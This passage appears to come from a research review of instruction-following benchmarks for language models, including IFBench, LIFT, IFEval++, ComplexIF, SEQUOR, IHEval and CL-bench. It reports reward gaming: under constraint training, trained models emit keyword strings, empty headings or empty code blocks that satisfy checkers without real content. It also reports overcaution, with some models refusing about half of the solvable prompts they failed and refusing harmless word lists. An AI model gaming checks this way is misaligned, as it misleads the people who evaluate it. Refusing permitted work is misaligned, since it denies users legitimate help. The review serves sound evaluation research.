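The threshold of 7 is about the average score that this reward model gives. The AlpacaEval score recovered almost completely, to 31.6. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the cost as slightly lower instruction following, but the IFBench score of 30 means that about three quarters of the gain on new constraints had gone. (This run lasted 1,100 steps, while 2,000 was typical in the other experiments, so shorter training may account for some of that.)

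The formula can also score the string of keywords higher than a correct solution. If each constraint is worth one point, the string earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for meeting all four, while a correct solution that meets only two earns 2 + 1 = 3.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked the same kind of decline during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could already chat on IFTrain. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median response to a separate set of prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, it was 18 words. Some responses contained only the required words, and later ones had empty section headings or repeated one phrase many times. If Tülu's responses also shrank, that would explain part of its fall on AlpacaEval, whose judge favours long responses.

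Their alternative is to put the content of the answer into the reward. In their own training set, LIFT-Train, the model drafts a document on a given topic. Some constraints are of the usual kind, such as using the word "tournament" three times, and others state what a section has to cover, such as the origins of the ice hockey world championships. An LLM judge decides whether the text meets the second kind. A document that satisfies every formatting rule and says nothing earns almost no reward. These are the scores after 180 steps, with the change from the starting model in brackets:

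| Benchmark | Start | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which neither training set imitates, grade responses against criteria that people wrote for each prompt, including some about content. The changes in these scores are small enough that chance could explain some of them, so the shrinking responses are better evidence of harm than the 1.8-point loss. The table clearly shows that each model improved a lot on the test that resembled its training and hardly at all on the other kind. The model that gained sixteen points on IFBench did not improve on the broader tests. Training on LIFT-Train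 avoided the collapse in response length but barely improved IFBench scores.

LIFT-Train probably avoided the collapse because of its content requirements, though the two training sets also differ in topic and format. To make the sets more alike, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version of LIFT-Train with short prompts in IFEval's style, and the responses again kept a normal length.

### General skill or practice?

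The small-model experiments suggest that constraint training transfers to new constraints of the same sort but not much further. For the leading models of 2026, the best available evidence on transfer is their performance on tests that look different from IFBench.

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on LIFT-Bench, the test that goes with their training set. In most of its tasks, each constraint applies to a single section of the document, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these. In the rest, every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval and IFBench. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 on these whole-response tasks, although they have far fewer constraints, and no model scored above 0.85, whereas IFBench scores are high. The tasks themselves may be partly responsible, since the much weaker GPT-5 nano also averaged 0.71 on them, although it trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.37 on the others.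 The program that generates the tasks doesn't check a task's constraints against one another, so some of the whole-response tasks may contain clashes that no model can resolve.

Another question is which constraints are worth generalizing to. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that theirs may seem unnatural, because they had to be easy to verify. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, a 2026 account of building a company's in-house model, makes the same criticism of IFEval and IFBench. It describes a replacement drawn from the company's own traffic. A language model extracts the constraints from real requests and writes programs to check them, and about a third of the requests pass the quality checks. The resulting 1,000 prompts tend to require data in JSON, a format that other software can read, with rules about which fields must be present and what values they may hold. It is unclear whether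 a model that can write a paragraph using only one vowel would also do well on these prompts.

Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't reliably improve constraint scores either. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) compared three base models with and without an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) trained on instruction data. The adapter didn't improve scores under the strict criteria of IFEval or IFBench, but it did raise them on FollowBench, another test of constraints.

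### IFEval++

While IFBench changes the constraints, Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's constraints and changed the prompts around them. They took 48 IFEval prompts that set a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fluctuated from one step to the next. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail, although the second limit is easier to meet.

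For the full benchmark, IFEval++, they used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, in three ways:

- **Rewording:** the same request and constraints in other words.
- **Distraction:** an extra constraint, which the program doesn't check, such as leaving one blank line between paragraphs.
- **Reconfiguration:** a different number or a different task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400".

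A second model, which could see the code of the checking programs, filtered out faulty variants. The benchmark's score, reliable@k, is the share of groups of k related prompts in which the tested model passes all k. With the original prompt and its nine variants, k is 10.

| Model | IFEval | Reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9% |
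| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of the 46 models and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

It would be easy to read these drops as proof that models had memorised IFEval, but most of the drop is a result of the measure. Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even for a model that has never seen the benchmark. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on every prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only

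0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of the time. It managed 78.4%, because its failures cluster on the same groups of prompts.

The scores for pairs of prompts are a better check on memorisation. GPT-5 passed both prompts in a pair at least 93% of the time with each of the three methods used to write the variants. Its accuracy on the altered prompts must therefore be at least 93%, close to its score on the originals. For users, though, reliable@10 shows that the best model tested would fail on some near-equivalent version of about one request in five.

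Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on more variants of IFEval's prompts, and its reliability rose steadily, while general instruction data lowered it slightly. Another remedy, which needs no further training, is to generate several responses and use a program to select one that passes, though this works only for constraints a program can check. With three tries per prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat Llama-3.3-70B.

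### Does reasoning weaken adherence to constraints?

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with maths and programming. In 2025, several groups reported that it made models worse at following constraints, even though the tests score only the final answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to reason step by step before answering IFEval's prompts. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. When the researchers read the cases where reasoning had changed the result, they found that it helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual demands, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but forgot a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in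 a response that had to be entirely in another language.

But most of those models were not trained specifically to reason, and the effect was much smaller in models that were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its built-in thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 83.3%. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their training.

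*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same models, which kept the parameters constant. Thinking lowered the prompt-level IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged.

Although these averages are small, 10% to 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse for Qwen3, and 19% to 24% did for Hunyuan. Some of that may be ordinary instability, since rewording a prompt can also change the outcome, and the study didn't compare the two effects. But the effect of thinking also depended on the type of constraint. It helped with constraints that need planning across the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts, and hurt with those that depend on exact local form, where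 one stray character causes a failure.

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing Qwen3's results, which would normally make the pattern suspect. But the pattern also held for all four Hunyuan models, with gains of 11 to 20 points on planning and losses of 5 to 10 points on exact form. Differences in response length explain much of the loss, at least for Qwen3, where the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 among pairs of responses of similar length.

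Some evidence suggests that reasoning can help models follow unfamiliar constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason before answering, the models scored 47% to 54% on IFBench. Chat models given constraint training without the reasoning format scored 45% to 46%. The two groups had different starting points, and the reasoning models could write responses five times as long, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more reliable on IFEval++, especially GPT-5-mini, but made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

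Ren, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Trade-off* that training a model for either instruction following or reasoning need not damage the other. They trained reasoning models on a mixture of constrained requests, maths and science. Programs checked the simple constraints. For the others, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small reward model on the reasoning model's own responses, counting a response written before a constraint was added as a failure to meet it and one written afterwards as a success. A 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. Its average on six reasoning benchmarks stayed at 52.0%, as gains on some offset drops of one to three points on two sets of competition maths problems.

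In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models on one skill at a time and gave them 32 tries at every IFEval prompt. After RLVR on maths, Qwen3-8B followed constraints better on average, with its success rate up by 6.5 points. But the share of prompts it got right at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points, a loss that the average hides. On more prompts, its responses now all succeeded or all failed. This leaves fewer prompts useful for later training with GRPO, which can learn only from prompts where some responses succeed and others fail.

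In the other direction, RLVR on constraints clearly harmed maths. The models began to open with an answer instead of working through the steps, and they solved fewer competition problems even with many tries. When Wei, Su and colleagues controlled the opening of the response, the success rate changed with it, so the models had not simply lost the ability to reason. This is a milder version of what happened to the flower problem, because a reward for meeting constraints does not depend on the working. On MathIF and ReasonIF, two tests that require a response to be correct and obey a constraint, improvements in either skill only partly carried over.

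## What happens when constraints accumulate over a conversation?

IFEval and IFBench attach only a few constraints to a request, usually all in one message. In longer chats, people often add constraints as they go and expect the earlier ones to still apply. Researchers first tested longer lists of constraints within a single message and later spread them over whole conversations.

### Adding constraints and splitting requests

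FollowBench, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a plain instruction and adds one constraint at each level, up to five. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples. Programs can't check many of these, so GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones. In a review of such tests in *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reports that almost all of the 13 models tested did worse at the fifth level than at the first.

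FollowBench's design should isolate the effect of one more constraint, but the evidence is limited. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) point out that FollowBench has only 17 prompts per level that mix different kinds of constraint, and that scores on these prompts sometimes rise from one level to the next.

They also found that an LLM judge can hide most of the decline. They gave models 216 of IFEval's requests with one to ten compatible constraints each, and graded the responses with programs and with GPT-4o. With five constraints, the programs passed 57% of the responses and GPT-4o passed 82%. With ten, the programs passed 21% and GPT-4o passed 66%. GPT-4o is old by now, but FollowBench's original results depend on an even older judge.

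*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits a finished request into a rubric of yes/no questions. For example, a request for a 500-word essay on climate change in a respectful tone might produce one question each about topic, length and tone. The benchmark has 500 requests and 2,250 questions, and the harder requests span 72 fields. A judge answers each question separately, so the result shows which requirement a response missed.

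InFoBench checks each response with yes/no questions, and its main score is the share answered "yes". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 89%. A request has 4.5 questions on average, so if the misses were spread at random, only about 59% of GPT-4's responses would have none.

### AdvancedIF

He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had people write all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics for AdvancedIF, while FollowBench's criteria came from a language model. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its criteria, up to 20 of them, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a customer had meant. For prompts that test memory of earlier turns, the writer first chatted with a language model and then wrote the final request. The team kept a prompt only if a model's response to it broke an instruction, so scores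 are probably lower than they would be on ordinary requests.

OpenAI's o3-mini checks the criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every one. These are the percentages of passes with reasoning switched on:

| What the prompt tests | Prompts | Criteria, average | Turns, average | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
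| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 53.8 |
| Mean of the three | | | | 77.9 | 74.7 | 63.8 |

GPT-5 had the highest mean of the models tested. All three models did better on single requests than on conversations, even though the prompts about earlier turns have fewer criteria. This suggests that conversations add a difficulty of their own. But the comparison isn't controlled, because each row has different prompts and some may be harder.

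He and colleagues also used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, rewarding it for satisfying a whole rubric and adding criteria to discourage responses that exploit the judge. The model's AdvancedIF score rose by 6.7 points.

### How ComplexIF builds a conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) combines IFBench's constraints with AdvancedIF's conversations. In one task, a user asks for a poem that puts three words in quotation marks and follows each with an unquoted explanation. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of every sentence must be the first word of the next. In the fourth and final message, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version, but both rules still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the first rule but narrowly broke the second by ending one sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light".

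The tested model writes only the final response. The earlier replies are supplied in the conversation and are the same for every model. As in IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, the model fails the task if it misses even one constraint, whichever message that constraint came from.

To build the tasks, the researchers took requests from existing benchmarks, removed their constraints and had a language model write the user's side of the conversation. They worked new constraints into the user's messages. A strong model played the assistant and then wrote up to eight final responses. The researchers kept the task only if at least one of these responses met every constraint, which removes contradictory requests like those found in IFEval.

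The benchmark has two parts, which Xu and colleagues call splits:

- **The programmatic split** has 1,245 tasks with four to ten user messages and one to three of IFBench's constraints. Programs check the responses. GPT-5.4 played the assistant in most of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in the rest.
- **The rubric split** has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF's, with 6.8 criteria on average. LLM judges check most of the criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of these tasks and played the assistant.

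The rubric split covers requirements that no program could check. In one task, the system prompt tells the model to act as a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023, and to admit this when asked about later trends. The user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the tone, hashtags and emoji right, but confidently described the trends of June 2024.

### ComplexIF's scores

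These are pass rates on the programmatic split, in percent:

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 |

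The best model passed fewer than half of the tasks. With three constraints, most models' pass rates were roughly a third of what they were with one constraint, while the two Gemini models' rates were about half.

But accumulation explains only part of the low scores, since the average model failed two thirds of the tasks with a single constraint. Some of IFBench's constraints are very hard. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The two Gemini models managed this in 6 of 62 attempts, and the other 12 models never did. The filter also keeps tasks that a strong model solved only once in eight tries. In an analysis of 1,168 of the tasks, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 models.

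Models scored much higher with more reasoning. Turning on thinking raised the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of the 9-billion-parameter version from 16.0% to 28.0%, but it also increased the two models' average output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7% at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high.

Thinking slightly lowered the older Qwen3 models' scores on IFEval. The different result on IFBench fits Senthil Kumar's finding that thinking helps with constraints that need planning, since many of IFBench's constraints do.

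The gain from thinking also affects comparisons in the table, because Xu and colleagues ran the Claude and Gemini models with thinking on and the Qwen models with it off. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 27B would have ranked above Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

On the rubric split, models met about 91% of the criteria but passed only 53% to 77% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges, came first with an average of 76.5% across the judges.

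Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 82.0% when it was the judge, but it also ranked first when GPT-5.5 judged, with 73.3%, and when GPT-OSS 120B did, with 74.2%. Judging itself therefore doesn't explain its rank. Its role in making the tasks is harder to rule out. A task entered the rubric split only if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed it at least once, and it wrote the earlier replies in every conversation. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 judged, so even a small advantage from this role could have decided the order.

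The three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, but the choice of judge changed a model's score by five to nine points, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

The 14 models don't include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or anything newer, though other researchers tested those two earlier in 2026. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 handle such conversations.

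### Do constraints fail independently?

If constraints fail independently, as the earlier estimate for GPT-4 on IFEval assumed, a model that meets each one with probability p meets all k with probability pᵏ. Here are some invented values of p:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

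Under this model, a modest failure rate for each constraint is enough to make the pass rate fall steeply, even if the constraints don't interfere with one another and the language model isn't overloaded.

In practice, failures may cluster in the same responses. Suppose a model writes 100 responses to prompts with two constraints and meets each constraint in 50 of them. About 25 responses will meet both constraints if the failures are independent, but 50 will if the same responses always fail both.

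In ComplexIF's results, failures cluster somewhat within tasks. In tasks with three constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all three in 22% of tasks, but it did so in 31.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the constraints and all three in 15.3% of tasks, compared with a predicted 8%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in all 14 models and attribute it to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet.

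The average share of individual constraints met was 33% in tasks with one constraint, 40% with two and 38% with three. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder. However, a second constraint is unlikely to make the first one easier, so the rise from 33% to 40% suggests that the tasks differ in other ways. The filter may be responsible, because it keeps a task with several constraints only if the strong model has a realistic chance of meeting them all at once, which favours easier constraints. If so, the figures could hide a real decline as constraints are added.

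Vasileva's August 2026 study controls for this. A program combined one to twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and rejected combinations that clash. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured on prompts with only one, stayed about the same however many were combined. Each prompt asked for a short text in a single message, and programs checked every constraint.

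With k constraints in the prompt, the share of individual constraints that the 15 models met was close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Responses met a given constraint 72% of the time with one constraint, 61% with three and 41% with eight, so each constraint becomes gradually harder to meet as others are added. The share of responses that met every constraint fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight.

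With the average of 41%, the simple formula gives a pass rate below 0.1% for eight constraints, far less than 5.7%. Independence could still hold, because the average mixes strong and weak models. If one model meets 90% of constraints and another 10%, their average is 50%, and the formula gives 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. But the first model would pass 43% of prompts with eight constraints and the second almost none, so their average pass rate would be about 22%.

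To test independence more directly, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for each pair of constraints, separately for each model. The average was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The exceptions were mostly pairs that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences tends to break every rule about sentences. Failures were more independent than in ComplexIF, perhaps because the short essays were all about equally hard to write.

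GPT-5.5 did best, and its pass rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three or fewer. The kind of constraint also mattered. Models almost always wrote the required number of sentences or included the required words when that was the only constraint. But across all prompts, they got the number of sentences right only 54% of the time and included the words 80% of the time.

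Some of the low scores have other causes. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, so it had been running out of tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Models also met some requirements through loopholes. For example, 82% of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks did so with empty ones.

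Vasileva then tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Letting it check and revise its response helped slightly, and taking the best of five attempts raised the limit by one or two constraints. If the five attempts had been independent, the gain should have been more than twice as large, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

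### Thousands of keywords

IFScale uses far more instructions, all of the same simple kind. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. A program counted how many appeared. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason before answering, were almost perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and some others, including Llama 4 Scout, dropped quickly to between 7% and 15% accuracy. Models were most likely to include words near the top of the list over later ones when it had 150 to 200 words. This bias faded at 300 or more, and they missed words throughout the list.

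These limits are out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test and found that newer models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, then enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words when given 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half that number, and sometimes refused because the list happened to contain words that sounded dangerous together.

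GPT-5.5 managed thousands of instructions on one test and fewer than seven on another. Two differences between the tests explain most of this gap. IFScale only requires certain words to appear, which is among the easiest requests in Vasileva's pool and doesn't restrict the rest of the text much. IFScale also reports the share of instructions followed, so a model that misses 50 of 5,000 words still scores 99%, but it would fail a test that required all of them. A model with a 99% chance of including each of 100 words would include them all only 37% of the time.

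### Ten turns or fifty?

Results from ComplexIF and SEQUOR, a benchmark from May 2026, seem to conflict on whether models lose track of constraints as a conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues found no effect of length in conversations of four to ten user messages. The pass rate rose by 0.53 points per additional message, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could be zero. Models also met constraints from the first message about as often as those from recent messages.

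*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of 50 turns, with GPT-OSS 120B judging every response. Its constraints come from real conversations with chatbots, and one requires all responses to be snarky. The researchers kept a constraint only if models usually broke it when they weren't asked to follow it, which rules out easy ones like some of IFEval's word limits. They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

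| Constraints in the conversation | Fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, average | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because the first turn has one constraint and the last has three. But even with all three in force, models did worse when the constraints had been added one at a time than when all three had been there from the start. When a user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level and then fell again, often faster than before.

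Some of the decline may have occurred because Canaverde and colleagues cut off the beginning of any conversation that became too long for a model, which could remove the constraint itself. They also tested conversations where the constraints changed often and the current ones were never more than 15 turns old. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, so lost text can't be the whole explanation.

The two results are compatible. A fall of 26% over 49 turns is about half a percent per turn. ComplexIF's average pass rate is about 25%, so the same proportional decline would lower it by less than 0.2 points per message, too little for Xu and colleagues to detect between four and ten messages.

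The tests also differ in whose earlier replies the model sees. In SEQUOR, the model sees its own, so if it forgets to be snarky in turn 12, it then has an example of itself not being snarky. ComplexIF supplies replies from a strong model. In the conversation about the poem, those replies follow the rules, which may remind the model being tested to follow them too.

An earlier test suggests that models struggle partly because they have trouble finding the constraints in the conversation. In MMMT-IF, from 2024, models answer questions about images over as many as 20 turns while receiving new constraints on the form of their answers. Kutomanov reports that repeating all the constraints at the end of the prompt raised the share that models followed by 22 points on average. Those models are now old, and no similar experiment seems to exist for ComplexIF or SEQUOR.

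### When instructions conflict

In the tests so far, the constraints in force are meant to be compatible. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does when two instructions conflict. It ranks instructions by their source, with the system prompt first, then the user's message, the earlier conversation and the output of tools such as a search engine. The model should follow the instruction from the higher-ranked source.

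Some of its tasks use IFEval's data, with the formatting rules in the system prompt and the request in the user's message. In others, the system prompt sets a language-processing task and the user asks for a different one. In a third kind, the model plays a security system that may grant access only to someone with the right password.

A model can fail such a test because it ranks the instructions wrongly or because it can't do the task at all. *IHEval* therefore includes a reference setting without the conflict. For example, if a model scored 80% in that setting and 45% under conflict, the conflict would have lowered its score by 35 percentage points.

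A program that gave one point for each instruction obeyed could not correctly score responses to conflicting instructions. If the system prompt requires lowercase letters and the user asks for capitals, either choice gets one point out of two, although only the lowercase response is correct.

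## What did the change of test leave unmeasured?

Researchers call all five kinds of test in this table "instruction following," but the tests differ in what is new to the model and which parts of an answer they score.

| Kind of test | What is new to the model | Correctness | Form | Variation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tasks (FLAN, T0, Super-NaturalInstructions) | The type of task | Scored | Rank classification ignores it; ROUGE-L mixes it with correctness | Reported for FLAN and T0 |
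| Human preference on users' prompts (InstructGPT) | The customer | Part of an overall judgment | Part of the same judgment, plus a yes/no question on constraints | Not reported |
| AI-judged chat (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench) | Nothing in particular | Part of an overall judgment | Part of the same judgment | Not reported |
| Verifiable constraints (IFEval, IFBench) | The type of constraint, in IFBench only | Almost never scored | Scored | Only in IFEval++ |
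| Rubrics (AdvancedIF, ComplexIF) | The prompt or conversation | Scored if a criterion covers it | Scored if a criterion covers it | Not reported |

Only the oldest tests used types of task that were new to the model. Before IFEval++, they were also the only tests covered here that reported how much the wording of an instruction affected performance.

A few recent tests again measure the effect of wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) audits constraint tests for this effect. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate devices, compares nine models across eight styles of instruction. Direct, explicit wording gave the best average result, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7 points higher with it than with template wording. Colloquial wording lowered the average, while irrelevant asides made little difference to most models.

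### Practice that testers can't rule out

Wei and colleagues tested their model on types of task they had kept out of its instruction tuning. That would no longer be enough to ensure the tasks were new to a model, because some developers now put instruction data into pretraining too. The web text that newer models learn from may also include the published prompts of FLAN and T0.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much difference such practice makes. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-answering data to pretraining or choosing the mix of pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider this cheating, because the model doesn't have to see the test's own questions.

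They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023 on the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K maths problems. Newer models tend to be larger and to have more training data, so the researchers fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead for the same computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

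Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

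Another experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead under rank classification. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same both times, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format.

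The proposed remedy is to give all models the same practice before comparing them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how well a model does a task without practice, which was the question in FLAN. The alternative is to write tasks that no pretraining data could contain.

### Invented laws and undocumented languages

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 bodies of new material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a made-up product. The experts invented some of the material, altered real facts for some, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Each body averages about 10,000 tokens, and the 1,899 tasks require a model to apply what it has just read. A model without the material solved less than 1% of the tasks.

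In one task, the model reads the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous goods, using a command that isn't in the documentation and would bypass the safety checks. The model is supposed to refuse the command and write a safe version of the delivery with documented commands. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its safe version left out the compulsory request for airspace and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

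Of the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, at 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. Scores have risen slowly since. In September 2026, the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) listed Hy4-preview at 27.6%, Kimi K3 at 27.0% and Qwen3.8 at 23.9%. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gives the best reported result as 28.1%, which GPT-5.1 reached with an added procedure that extracts the requirements from the material, then checks and repairs the answer.

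These figures make the models look worse at reading than they are, because a response must meet all of a task's criteria, an average of 16.6. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve only about 24% of its tasks. The criteria seem fair, though. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the material. Only 0.4% had no basis there, and the rest were too short to judge.

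CL-bench also tests skills other than learning new rules. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failed responses contained a format error, and all the models did worse as the material got longer. A FLAN-style definition of a sentence or two would avoid the length problem, but it's hard to define a truly new task in so few words.

A little-documented language is another source of new tasks. Kalamang has so little published text that models are unlikely to have learned it in pretraining, but it has a 500-page grammar book. An earlier test, *Machine Translation from One Book*, put the book in the prompt and asked models to translate, with apparently good results. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations separately. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much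 its characters and words overlapped with those of a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, yet they helped much less than the examples. Given the examples with the book's word-by-word glosses, the model scored 33.7 when translating into Kalamang, and adding the explanations raised that by less than a point. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that their T5 model did better with two worked examples than with a definition. But the book describes Kalamang for linguists and isn't meant to teach it. Aycock and colleagues also found that grammatical information did help with more analytical tasks, such as choosing the grammatical version of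 a sentence.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that a grammar raised GPT-4.1's score on Kalamang from 16.1 to 40.5 on the same measure, but with a different set-up.

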